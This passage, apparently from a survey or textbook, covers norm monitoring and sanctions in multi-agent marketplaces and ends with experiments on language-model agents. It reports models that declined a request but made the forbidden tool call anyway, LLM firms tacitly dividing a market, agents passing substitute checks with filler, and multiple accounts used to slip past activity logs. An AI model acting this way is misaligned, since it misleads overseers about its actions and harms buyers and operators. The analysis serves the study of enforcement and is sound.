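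The difficulty resembles the one with the secret number. Whether A stays out of the south because of B depends on what A would have done without B, and the record of what A did cannot show that.

The harm also comes from the bids that A and B do not make, and a mediator cannot refuse a missing bid. If it refused A's northern bids instead, the northern customers would lose their only offer.

The operator could instead adopt a stricter norm that the mediator can check, such as accepting a seller's bids in one region only if the seller has already bid in the other. This would exclude an honest seller whose vans cannot reach the south, and A and B could easily get round it. If B intends to supply a southern customer for 100, A can bid 500 for the same contract and be sure of losing. To block such a bid, the mediator would have to detect that A didn't mean it seriously, but that depends on A's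 reasons, which the ledger doesn't record.

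## How violations are detected and at what cost

A mediator has to decide before an action takes effect, but a monitor can use evidence that appears afterwards. The marketplace, for example, can fine a seller because of a courier's scan or a buyer's complaint that arrives a week later. Enforcement also depends on such evidence, since a violation that nobody notices goes unpunished. Someone has to pay for the monitoring, and even careful monitors miss violations and raise false alarms.

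### Where to put the monitors

In the simplest arrangement, one central monitor receives a copy of every bid, payment and message in the marketplace. It can compare the actions of different agents, for instance by adding up the spending of five agents with the same principal. But the monitor has to process everything, and Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, note that this limits performance when there are many agents. If the monitor fails, nothing checks any of the marketplace's norms.

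A distributed layer of monitors divides the work. In a design that Modgil and colleagues published in 2009, observers listen to all the agents' messages and report relevant facts to monitors, which decide whether anyone has broken a norm. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2012), in *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS*, reduce the traffic by sending each component only the events it has subscribed to. Their architecture, for an agent platform called Magentix, has a Norm Manager that determines when a norm applies and a Norm Enforcer that watches the agents it applies to. The marketplace's delivery norm would work like this:

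1. The operator registers the norm, and the Norm Manager subscribes to payment events.
2. A buyer pays for a crate of lamps, so the Norm Manager announces that the norm now applies.
3. The Norm Enforcer subscribes to delivery events for that seller.
4. If a delivery event arrives in time, the Norm Enforcer can reward the seller. If the seventh day ends first, it sanctions the seller.

The Norm Enforcer also sanctions a seller that gives up its role while it still has a delivery to make. When the Norm Manager's inbox is about to overflow, it can create a copy of itself to handle new norms.

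This design's weakness is that it assumes an event did not happen if the Norm Enforcer receives no report of it. If the courier's scanner breaks, the Norm Enforcer fines a seller that delivered on time. When a prohibition expires and no forbidden event has been reported, the Norm Enforcer rewards the agent for complying, so an agent that hid its violation would receive a bonus. Agents report some events themselves, and a violator has no reason to report its own violation. Criado and colleagues leave violations that occur outside the institution to future work, and they report no performance measurements for the architecture.

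The participants can observe some of what the operator can't. A buyer knows whether the lamps work, and a seller may hear that two rivals have divided the market. But Criado and colleagues object that if a platform leaves monitoring to the participants, every programmer has to build it into their own agent. Participants may also lie or not bother to look.

| Arrangement | What it observes | Where it fails |
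|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | Everything that passes through the operator's software | Slows down as agents join, and misses whatever happens outside the software |
| Distributed layer | The messages it overhears or the events it subscribes to | Depends on complete reports, and still misses most outside events |
| Participants | Their own dealings, including goods and conversations outside the software | Need a reason to look and to report honestly |

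An operator can combine methods of detection, for example by checking payments centrally and relying on buyers to inspect goods. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, treats the choice of monitors as a budgeting problem, in which each possible monitor has a cost and can determine the state of only part of the system. Unless the budget covers monitors for the whole system, some actions will go unobserved.

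### Runs that look the same

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, define exactly when a monitor with a limited view can recognise a violation. Write *r* for the run that actually takes place and *m*(*r*) for the set of runs that the monitor considers possible. An ideal monitor always narrows the set to *r* alone. With any other monitor, there are three cases:

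- If every run in *m*(*r*) breaks the norm, the monitor detects a violation.
- If every run in *m*(*r*) complies, it detects compliance.
- If some runs break the norm and others comply, it cannot decide.

A monitor is sound if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every real violation. It detects a violation when every run it has not ruled out is a violation, so a monitor that never rules out the true run is always sound. A limited view therefore causes missed violations, but it causes false alarms only if the operator also acts on undecided cases, where only some of the remaining runs are violations. The other source of false alarms is a monitor that rules out what really happened, as a noisy camera might.

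Suppose a seller with one painting must list it in exactly one of two auctions. A monitor in the first auction observes a listing there, so it considers two runs possible: "first only", which complies, and "both", which doesn't. A monitor in the second auction also observes a listing and is left with "second only" and "both". Neither can decide alone. Together they can, because "both" is the only run that belongs to both sets. Bulling and colleagues define the combination of two monitors as this overlap:

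(*m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂)(*r*) = *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*)

*A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification* (Testerink, Bulling and Dastani) applies the idea to a network of local monitors that take inputs from one another.

Combining monitors helps only if at least one of them can observe something that distinguishes a violation from compliance. If sellers agree by telephone to divide the market, more monitors inside the marketplace wouldn't expose them, but somebody who overheard the call could.

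### Checking a substitute for the norm

If better monitors cost too much, the operator can replace the norm with one that its existing monitors can check. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, illustrate this with a stretch of road that has a limit of 60 mph. The camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70, and for simplicity cars travel at 60, 70 or 80:

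| Speed | Real norm: at most 60 | Camera's reading | Substitute norm: at most 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Complies | 70 or less | Complies |
| 70 mph | Violates | 70 or less | Complies |
| 80 mph | Violates | Over 70 | Violates |

The camera can check the substitute perfectly, but cars that travel at 70 go undetected. Alechina and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best substitute, the one that leaves the fewest violations of the real norm undetected. A ban on all three speeds would leave none undetected, but it would also penalise every driver who kept to 60. The comparison therefore makes sense only among substitutes that do not penalise anyone who obeyed the real norm.

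The choice of equipment also changes which norm is enforced in place of the original. A few accurate cameras in effect prohibit speeding only near a camera, whereas many crude ones prohibit it everywhere, but only when drivers exceed the limit by a lot.

Agents that know the substitute can aim to satisfy only that. Drivers who learn about the camera may settle at 70, so the operator could miss more violations after adopting the substitute. Alechina and colleagues also mention a university that wants lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge feedback, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer could pass this check with filler, which takes some effort to write but almost none for a language-model agent. If the marketplace required a 100-word description of every item, the description would be poor evidence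 that anyone had looked at the goods.

### Working out what nobody saw

Criado and Such leave the norm and the monitors unchanged and infer unobserved actions from the observed ones. In their example, three robots move between six offices at every step, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some corridors. Robot 1 starts in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*.

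During the first step, the monitor observes only robot 1, which moves from *a* to *b*. During the second, it observes robot 3 leaving *a*. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from *e* to *a* in the first step, and it broke the norm because robot 1 was in *a* when that step began. Robot 2 could go from *d* only to *a* or *e*, both occupied at the start, so the monitor can detect a violation even though it can't determine which office robot 2 entered. But robot 2 had no lawful move, so the operator should probably look for a fault in the norm before punishing the robot.

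Criado and Such tested two versions of this method. The full version searches for every combination of actions that fits the observations, which takes too long in large systems. The approximate version considers each unobserved agent separately. They simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, and compared the approximate version with a monitor that makes no inferences:

| Corridors with cameras | Violations detected without inference | Violations detected with inference |
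|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

The figures with inference include cases like robot 2's, where the monitor can infer that an agent broke the norm but not how. The approximate version did about as well as the full version in buildings small enough for the full version to handle.

In a further test with randomly generated agents, actions and norms, the approximate version detected 44% of violations even when it observed no actions, compared with 2% for the ordinary monitor. That figure was high largely because of the set-up. The monitor could always tell whether an agent had done nothing, and each role allowed at most a tenth of the possible actions, which left few alternatives to rule out. The advantage shrank as the number of actions grew. In large systems, inference raised detection from 53% to 98% with 2 possible actions, but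 only from 31% to 39% with 128.

An agent that can browse the web and run its own programs has far more than 128 possible actions, so inference would probably add little. It could also produce false accusations, because the guarantee that no innocent agent is accused depends on the monitor having a complete list of what agents can do and what each action changes. If robot 2 could have taken a lift that wasn't on the list, it might have broken no rule.

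Gaps in observation also affect obligations and prohibitions differently. One observed action can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but to prove that an agent broke an obligation, the monitor has to account for everything the agent did instead. Criado and Such therefore leave the status of an obligation unknown when observations are missing, whereas the Norm Enforcer would impose a sanction.

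### How often an alarm is right

Many practical monitors don't reason from a list of possible runs. They score each action for how suspicious it looks and flag the high scores, so they make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 actions a week and 1% of them are violations. Its monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful actions:

- 100 violations × 0.95 = 95 true alarms
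- 9,900 lawful actions × 0.02 = 198 false alarms

About 32% of the alarms are correct (95 / (95 + 198)). Catching every violation would raise this only to about 34%, or 100 of 298 alarms. The false-alarm rate matters much more because there are 99 lawful actions for every violation. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

When enforcement reduces violations, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If violations fell from 100 to 10 and the monitor stayed the same, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 200 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

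In the original example, an operator that fined agents based on an alarm alone would fine about twice as many innocent agents as guilty ones, which would also weaken deterrence. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews would take about 49 hours a week, or half an hour for each violation found. A second automatic check with the same error rates would take less staff time. If its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 4 of the 198 false ones.

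Two checks are unlikely to be independent if both use language models that read the same material. For instance, a second model reading the shortened conversations that misled Im's checker would have missed the same evidence.

### Paying the participants to look

Fines could pay for monitoring, but an agent in an open system may leave before it pays and return under another identity. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes a scheme in which agents check one another and that needs no fines. Its example is a website whose norms forbid agents to post content such as copyrighted images and abusive comments.

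An agent must spend one token to post, and tokens have no other use. Before the post appears, the site asks for volunteers to check it and picks one at random. If the volunteer finds a violation, the site discards the post and the volunteer earns tokens. The scheme is partly regimentation, because violating posts that volunteers catch never appear. It contributes to enforcement by providing a way to reward agents for detecting violations.

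A volunteer who finds a post that breaks the norm earns 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the share of posts that break it. If one post in five is bad, the reward is five tokens. On average, a volunteer earns *b* × 1/*b* = 1 token per check, which is the price of a post.

The tokens circulate among the agents, which keeps the total constant. The poster's token goes to a randomly chosen agent that holds fewer than the maximum, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. If the site collected the tokens and paid the rewards itself, the total could drift by chance. With too many tokens in circulation, hardly anyone would need to volunteer, and with too few, many agents wouldn't have enough to post.

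#### Inadvertent violations

Suppose first that agents break the norm only by mistake, at a constant rate *b*, and that each agent volunteers to check posts whenever it holds fewer than *k* tokens. Mistakes keep happening however good the monitoring is, so checking keeps earning tokens. If the average holding is slightly below *k*, at least one agent is always willing to check, so every post gets checked and no bad post appears.

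Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents who care enough about the future, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy alone. This is also true if nobody ever volunteers, since every agent can then post without checking anything. The operator therefore has to announce the strategy it wants and ask agents to follow it.

#### Strategic violations

The result changes if agents break the norm on purpose because a bad post is worth more to them than a good one. If volunteers caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them, and volunteers would never earn a reward. Volunteers would then approve posts without reading them to save effort, and agents could safely submit bad posts again. There is therefore no equilibrium with perfect enforcement.

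The operator can still make violations as rare as it likes by checking posts at random. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the poster and a bad one is worth κ > 1. The site checks each submitted post with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post goes unchecked with probability 1/κ and is then worth κ, so on average it is worth 1, the same as a good post. If κ is 4, the site checks 75% of posts.

At that rate, agents have no reason to prefer either kind of post, so the operator needs another way to control how many are bad. It chooses a tolerable rate β\*, pays 1/β\* tokens for each bad post found, and keeps track of the actual rate β. It then sets the probability of a check to

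1 − β\* / (βκ)

If κ is 4 and the target rate of bad posts is 1%, the site checks 75% of posts when the actual rate is on target, 87.5% when it is twice the target, and 50% when it is half. More checking makes bad posts unprofitable, and less checking makes them profitable again, so the rate settles at the target. A quarter of posts then go unchecked, so about 0.25% of all submissions are bad posts that appear on the site.

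The operator thus needs a few agents to misbehave so that volunteers keep checking. It might avoid this by planting bad posts itself, but the model doesn't include that option. A lower target also makes the rewards larger and rarer. At one bad post in 1,000, the reward is 1,000 tokens, and most checks earn nothing.

#### Whether it is worth the cost

Some violations cost less than the monitoring. Suppose violations are inadvertent, each one that appears costs the operator *C*, and each check costs the volunteer α, both measured in units of what a post is worth. Without monitoring, the expected loss per post is *bC*. With monitoring, the agents lose *b* because the site discards their bad posts, and α in effort. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile overall if

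*bC* > *b* + α

If 1% of posts are bad and a check costs a tenth of a post's value, *C* must be more than 11 times that value.

Alechina and colleagues simulated the circulation of tokens with an average of two tokens per agent, *k* = 5 and *b* = 0.2. Over a million rounds, the distance between the simulated and predicted token distributions stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 agents and below 0.05 with 100. When the tokens started out as unevenly distributed as possible, the system still came close to the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent. They also tried paying each reward by taking one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one agent. This spared agents sudden losses but left more of them with no tokens.

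The researchers programmed the simulated agents to follow the volunteering rule, so the simulations test whether the tokens keep circulating. The claim that agents would choose to follow the rule depends on the proofs. If 1% of actions in a marketplace were violations, rewards would have to be 100 tokens, compared with five in the simulations. However, Alechina and colleagues report similar results for other settings.

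The scheme covers only norms that forbid single actions, which excludes late deliveries and agreements to divide the market. To detect such agreements, the marketplace could still use the scheme's idea of paying participants for evidence, for example by waiving the fine for the first seller to confess.

### Accounts, logs and language-model agents

A monitor that detects a violation still has to determine who committed it. The token scheme relies on digital signatures to identify the agent behind each post. A signature proves which account sent the post, but a hijacked language-model agent's signature is as valid as that of an agent that meant to break the norm. The operator may be unable to tell mistakes from deliberate violations or an attack by a third party. The two versions of the scheme need different checking rules, and neither covers an attack that suddenly raises the violation rate.

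New agents start without tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and rejoining. But a principal could run a hundred accounts at once, which is easy when the agents are copies of the same software. It would have a hundred times the chances to post and to receive other agents' tokens, and it might get to check its own posts. Alechina and colleagues argue that colluding agents gain nothing under their scheme, but they caution that this holds only for the agents and actions in their model. To preserve the result, the operator would have to limit how many accounts each principal has, which requires linking accounts to people or firms outside the software.

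Shared and multiple accounts also distort the activity log that path-based policies, like those of Kaptein and colleagues, depend on. If two agents share an account, and one reads a confidential file while the other sends a harmless email, the log shows what looks like a leak. If one agent uses two accounts, it can read the file under one name and send the contents under the other, and each path looks harmless.

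The log should come from the software that carries out the actions, since an agent's own account of them may be wrong. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, models declined a request but made the forbidden call anyway. A log of tool calls would have recorded these violations, even where the model's stated reasoning gave no sign of them, whereas a log of replies would have recorded only refusals. However, a log of tool calls would cover only the tools that the operator runs. When an agent acts through another company's service, that company holds the record.

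The scheme also assumes that a volunteer who finds a violation can produce evidence that anybody can check in negligible time. This is plausible for a copied image, which the site can compare with the original, but much less so for a complaint that a listing is misleading, where language-model checkers may disagree or all miss the same problem. If the operator accepted such complaints without evidence that is quick to check, false alarms would return, and each successful accusation would earn the accuser 100 tokens.

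## How large a sanction must be and whether it can be collected

Grossi and colleagues' fine of 2 deterred overbidding because it followed every violation. When monitors miss some violations and accuse some innocent agents, the fine must be larger, and the violator must have enough to pay it.

### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a gamble. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the money value of the punishment, and U the utility the offender gets from an amount of money. The expected utility of the offence is then

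EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this account, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits.

The calculation is simpler for an agent that cares only about its average result. Write g for what it gains by violating a norm instead of complying, and S for the sanction. A violation is worth g − pS on average and compliance is worth 0, so the agent complies when

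pS ≥ g

(When the two sides are equal the agent is indifferent, and the examples below assume that it complies.)

Suppose the marketplace requires goods to match their description. A seller can save 100 by shipping cheaper lamps than it advertised, and the marketplace catches one such seller in four. With g = 100 and p = 0.25, the fine has to be at least 400.

That figure assumes that the marketplace never fines an honest seller. Let q be the probability that it wrongly sanctions an agent that complied, perhaps because a buyer lied. Compliance is now worth −qS, so the agent complies when −qS ≥ g − pS, or

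(p − q)S ≥ g

With q = 0.05, a fine of 400 is too small:

| Fine | Average result of cheating | Average result of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 − 100 = 0 | −20 |
| 500 | 100 − 125 = −25 | −25 |

The smallest sufficient fine is 500, which is 100 divided by 0.20, the difference between p and q. If p equals q, no fine is large enough, because honest sellers are then as likely to pay it as cheats.

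A more sensitive monitor can therefore weaken deterrence. If the marketplace acted on weaker complaints, p might rise from 0.25 to 0.35 and q from 0.05 to 0.20. It would catch more cheats, but the gap between p and q would shrink from 0.20 to 0.15, and the necessary fine would rise to about 667.

The marketplace also fines some honest sellers by mistake. With a fine of 500, honest sellers lose an average of 25 per sale, so one that makes less than 25 on a sale would do better to leave. Better detection reduces this loss. If the marketplace caught half the cheats with the same rate of false alarms, a fine of about 222 would be enough, and honest sellers would lose an average of about 11 per sale.

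### Fewer checks and larger fines

Inspections cost money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concludes that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to make the probability of punishment p very small and the fine f very large, keeping their product the same. There is less reason to increase punishments that also hurt people other than the offender, such as imprisonment. Closing a seller's account is partly such a punishment, because the seller's honest customers lose a supplier.

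False alarms make this policy harder to defend. Suppose the marketplace examines a random tenth of sales instead of all of them, so that p falls to 0.025 and q to 0.005. The necessary fine rises to 5,000. Honest sellers still lose an average of 25 per sale, but they are now fined 5,000 on one sale in 200 instead of 500 on one in 20. A small seller could absorb a mistaken fine of 500, but one of 5,000 might put it out of business.

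The trade-off also depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, people who like risk are deterred more by an increase in the probability of punishment than by an equal percentage increase in its size, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. People with experience of the courts commonly say that offenders respond more to the probability, which in this model means that offenders like risk. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in the United States that mostly show the same pattern. This evidence is about human offenders, and a principal can build an agent with a different attitude to risk. An operator that doesn't know the attitudes of the agents it has admitted shouldn't rely too heavily on very large fines that are rarely imposed.

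Becker minimises the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, which usually means leaving some offences undeterred. A fine below 500 might be reasonable for the marketplace if few sellers could save as much as 100 by cheating.

### Agents that cannot pay

A fine of 5,000 deters a seller who has only 300 no more than a fine of 300 would. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that cannot pay the full amount they are found liable for in court. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

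If the lamp seller has only a deposit of 300 to lose, the condition becomes

(p − 0.05) × 300 ≥ 100

so p has to rise from 0.25 to just over 0.38. The marketplace must catch about half as many cheats again. Eliminating false alarms wouldn't be enough by itself, since 0.25 × 300 is only 75.

Limited assets can also make parties careless. In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss ℓ. The efficient level minimises x + p(x)ℓ. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care. Under a negligence rule, where injurers who took proper care pay nothing, those with somewhat fewer assets than the harm they could cause still take proper care.

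Suppose packing lamps properly costs 10 and cuts the chance of a breakage from 20% to 5%. A breakage costs the buyer 100, so proper packing prevents an average loss of 15 and is worth doing. Under strict liability, a seller with assets of 60 saves only 9 in expected liability (0.15 × 60) by packing properly, so it won't. Under a negligence rule, proper packing removes its liability altogether and saves it 12 (0.20 × 60), so it packs properly. The marketplace then needs a way to check the packing, such as a photograph taken before dispatch.

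To collect fines from sellers with empty accounts, the marketplace could require a deposit from every seller before its first sale and deduct fines from it. The deposit has to grow with the number of open orders, or the marketplace has to limit that number for sellers with small deposits. If every seller deposited only 500, a seller with ten open orders could cheat on all of them and gain 1,000 while risking 500, so even certain detection would not deter it.

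Deposits also keep honest sellers out. If borrowing 500 costs 50 a year, a newcomer that expects an annual profit of 40 won't join, though a cheat that expects to make several hundred might. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes the same trade-off for such requirements in general. They can improve decisions about whether to take up a risky activity and how much effort to put into reducing its risks, but may undesirably exclude parties with few assets.

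Insurance would let a poor seller replace the deposit with a smaller premium, but the seller may not want to buy it. As Shavell's earlier paper points out, someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have paid. Making insurance compulsory solves this, but the seller then has less reason to take care unless the insurer can observe its precautions and charge accordingly. Insurance is also unsuitable for deliberate cheating, because an insurer that paid the fine would remove the deterrent.

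### Agents that come back under another name

An operator can close a cheat's account instead of fining it, but the cheat then loses only what it costs to start again. If a new account costs 20 and lets the cheat trade as well as the old one did, then S is 20, even if the ban is permanent. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) avoids relying on fines from such agents by paying monitors out of access fees. This funds the monitoring but doesn't make fines easier to collect.

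Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up past conduct under any name, but a player who has changed names looks the same as a newcomer. In every period, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them.

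When names are fixed, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and have others cooperate with it again. Players could instead all stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. That would deter defection under ideal conditions, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

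Putting newcomers at a disadvantage does work. They cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them, so a player with a good record has something to lose by changing names. Friedman and Resnick mention online trading of cards for the game Magic, in which a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

The lamp marketplace could get a similar effect through prices. If buyers paid new sellers 10 less on each of their first 50 sales, every new seller would lose 500, including honest newcomers and cheats that had lost their names and started again. That loss matches the fine calculated earlier.

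In the model, if errors are rare and the population is large, dues bring the average payoff per period to about

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each period, this is about 0.95, and if a quarter leave it is about 0.86. Each newcomer loses roughly half a unit over its whole stay, so the loss matters more where stays are short. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Some mistreatment of newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as names are free.

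An entry fee makes the dues explicit, and because everyone pays it on arrival, no authority has to decide who forfeits a deposit. But one fee rarely suits everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten periods on average, and a wealthy player feels the loss of a unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A player gains 1 by defecting, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 in total from taking part, so it stays away.

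Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant's true identity and issues each person at most one such name per community. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature transfers to a letter that contains the chosen name, so the intermediary certifies the name without seeing it. Newcomers who hold one of these names can start with everyone's trust, because they cannot abandon a bad record and return under a new name.

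Limiting each principal to one name removes the need for dues, but it requires a reliable register of identities. It works better for people than for firms, since a principal that can register ten companies might obtain ten names. A mistaken finding of guilt also does more harm, because the seller cannot trade under another name.

### Penalties that leave nothing to lose

A sanction can be large enough to deter most violations and still make the remaining ones worse. Suppose a seller has run out of the lamps it advertised. Sending lamps of a slightly lower grade would save it 20, and sending worthless copies would save it 100. The marketplace catches a quarter of substitutions of either kind and fines the seller 500 for each one it catches, so the expected fine is 125. Ignoring false alarms, the seller loses 105 on average by sending the lower grade and 25 by sending the copies. A seller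 that cannot get the right lamps in time will therefore send the copies, because they lose it less.

Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser of two offences marginal deterrence. The marketplace can restore it by reducing the fine for the lower grade to 100. Substituting the lower grade is then worth 20 − 25 = −5, which is better for the seller than sending copies but still worse than honesty. But somebody then has to judge how serious each violation was, and sellers will dispute these judgments.

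This remedy may not work if the seller has limited assets. If the seller has only 300 to lose, sending copies is worth 100 − 75 = 25, while sending the lower grade is worth 20 even with no fine, so no set of fines can make this seller prefer the lesser offence. The marketplace would have to catch copies more often, for example by inspecting the goods of sellers with small deposits.

A seller whose account is about to close is in a similar position. If the marketplace announces on the 1st that it will expel a seller on the 30th, the seller can cheat on every order in between. Escrow can prevent this, but a wrongly accused seller then goes without its income while it argues its case.

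### Penalties on the agent and on its principal

The calculations so far assume that whoever decides to cheat also bears the penalty. If a principal tells its agent to ship the cheaper lamps, the principal makes the choice and keeps the 100. Suppose the marketplace responds by lowering the agent's rating and suspending it, and the principal can replace the agent and its account for 5. The principal then faces a sanction of only 5, whatever the suspension does to the agent.

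The remedy is to charge the principal, either from its deposit or under a contract it signs when it joins. The marketplace must then link each agent to a person or firm, which excludes some honest participants who want to remain anonymous. The principal may also run its agents through a company that owns almost nothing, which brings back the problem of limited assets. A single deposit covering all of a principal's agents would at least stop the principal from treating each agent as disposable.

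An agent may violate a norm without its principal intending it, because the agent has a bug or an outsider has hijacked it. Charging the principal for such violations works like liability for accidents. It gives the principal a reason to choose a reliable agent and supervise it, provided the principal can tell which agents are reliable. Otherwise, the charge only makes participation more expensive. A developer that sold the same faulty agent to a hundred principals may be the only party able to repair it, but a marketplace can't easily fine a developer it has no contract with.

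The marketplace could apply a negligence rule here too, by excusing principals that took specified precautions, such as installing security updates. This would give principals with few assets a stronger reason to take those precautions. But a principal that ordered a violation might claim it was a malfunction, so an excused principal should still have to give up the 100.

### Sanctions without an authority

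Without an operator to hold deposits or close accounts, participants have to impose sanctions themselves. *Distributed Norm Enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2008) studies ostracism, in which agents block norm violators, in open multi-agent systems. In its simulations, complete ostracism was not always possible.

An invented trading network shows one way in which ostracism can fall short. Suppose a seller can reach a buyer only if intermediaries pass on its offer, and every route runs through two of them. Some intermediaries refuse to pass on offers from known cheats, and the rest pass on everything. A route stays open to a cheat only if neither intermediary blocks it. If intermediaries decide independently, the cheat's chance of reaching the buyer is:

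| Share of intermediaries that block | One route to the buyer | Five separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 76% |
| 80% | 4% | 18% |

A few intermediaries can isolate a cheat by blocking it where routes are scarce, but not in a densely connected network. News of the cheat's conduct probably travels faster in a dense network, though, so more intermediaries may know whom to block.

If only some agents ostracize a seller, the sanction in the deterrence condition is smaller. Suppose a seller expects 600 in future profits from the network. If the others cut off half its trade, it loses 300, which was too little to deter the lamp seller when the chance of detection was 0.25. To cost it 500, they would have to cut off five-sixths of its trade. A seller that plans to leave next week has almost no future profit to lose, so even complete ostracism would hardly deter it.

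Intermediaries also lose earnings when they block. One that earns 2 for each offer it passes on gives up 2 when it refuses one, while most of the benefit goes to buyers elsewhere. Punishing intermediaries that fail to block would require another round of sanctions, leading to the same regress that an operator faces with its enforcers.

False accusations may be harder to correct without a marketplace operator. If a rival spreads a false story that a seller ships copies, the seller has no one to appeal to, and intermediaries that never hear its denial go on blocking it. This raises q in the condition, and each participant may be working with different evidence.

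Ostracism, like closing an account, protects potential victims even when it fails to deter the cheat. If there are five routes and four in five intermediaries block, the cheat reaches only 18% of the buyers it tries to reach.

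## Whether language-model agents respond to sanctions

The deterrence condition, pS ≥ g, assumes that an agent takes possible losses into account. A language model owns nothing, and a fine doesn't change its internal parameters (its weights) unless somebody retrains it. If the marketplace takes 500 from a seller's account, the seller's agent will behave as before unless the loss affects it in some other way.

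### Three routes from a fine to an agent's behaviour

A sanction could influence a language-model agent through its context, the text the model is given when it produces each answer. If the context mentions that late delivery carries a fine, or that the agent paid one last week, the model may choose differently. The effect lasts only while that text stays in the context.

Sanctions could also influence an agent through training. A developer can adjust a model's weights to favour conduct that earned more once fines were deducted. An agent trained this way might keep to the delivery norm without a reminder.

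Finally, the fine could work through the principal, who loses money and then replaces the agent, rewrites its instructions or takes some decisions away from it. This can change what happens in the marketplace even if the agent never learns of the fine.

The operator of an open system has the most direct influence over information, because it can send each agent a notice. However, the principal decides what else the agent reads and may filter out the notice. The operator can't retrain other people's agents or make a fined principal react sensibly. The five experiments below test the information route, since none retrained a model or let a principal choose between agents.

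### Fines in a simulated duopoly

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines against a violation much like the breach of the marketplace's market-division norm. Two language models each run a firm in a Cournot duopoly. In every round, each firm decides how much of products A and B to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fall as the two firms' total output rises. One firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The firms cannot talk to each other. The setting comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm came to specialise in its cheaper product without being told to collude.

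Lin and colleagues' price formula shows what the firms gain by specialising. If the two firms together make Q units of a product, it sells for

P = 100 − Q/2

When each firm makes its best response to the other's output, they reach the competitive outcome in the first row:

| | Output of the firm that makes A cheaply | Price of each product | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 47 of A, 27 of B | 63 | 1,444 |
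| Dividing the market | 60 of A, none of B | 70 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm another 356 per round, and buyers pay more. It also requires restraint, because a firm that maximised each round's profit separately would start making its rival's product. If the rival makes 60 units of B and nothing else, the first firm could earn an extra 200 that round by making 20 units of B as well, which would cost the rival 600.

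Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe), based on how far each firm's specialisation and the concentration of each product's sales exceeded the competitive level. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. This sum is about 0.54 in the table's competitive outcome and 1 under complete division, which is 86% higher. Any excess above 80% counts as severe.

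They compared three regimes. One had no governance. In another, the prompt contained a written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output. In the third, a program examined the firms' output and moved offenders up a ladder of sanctions:

1. A warning costs the firm nothing.
2. A fine takes 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
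3. A suspension stops all the firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms could work their way back to good standing by diversifying for several rounds.

The fines are large enough in principle to deter firms from dividing the market. With the profits above, a firm that divides the market and pays the lowest fine every round keeps 1,170 of its 1,800, less than it would earn by competing. To remove the gain from dividing the market, the program would have to catch the firm in about 56% of rounds with the lowest fine, or about 20% with the highest.

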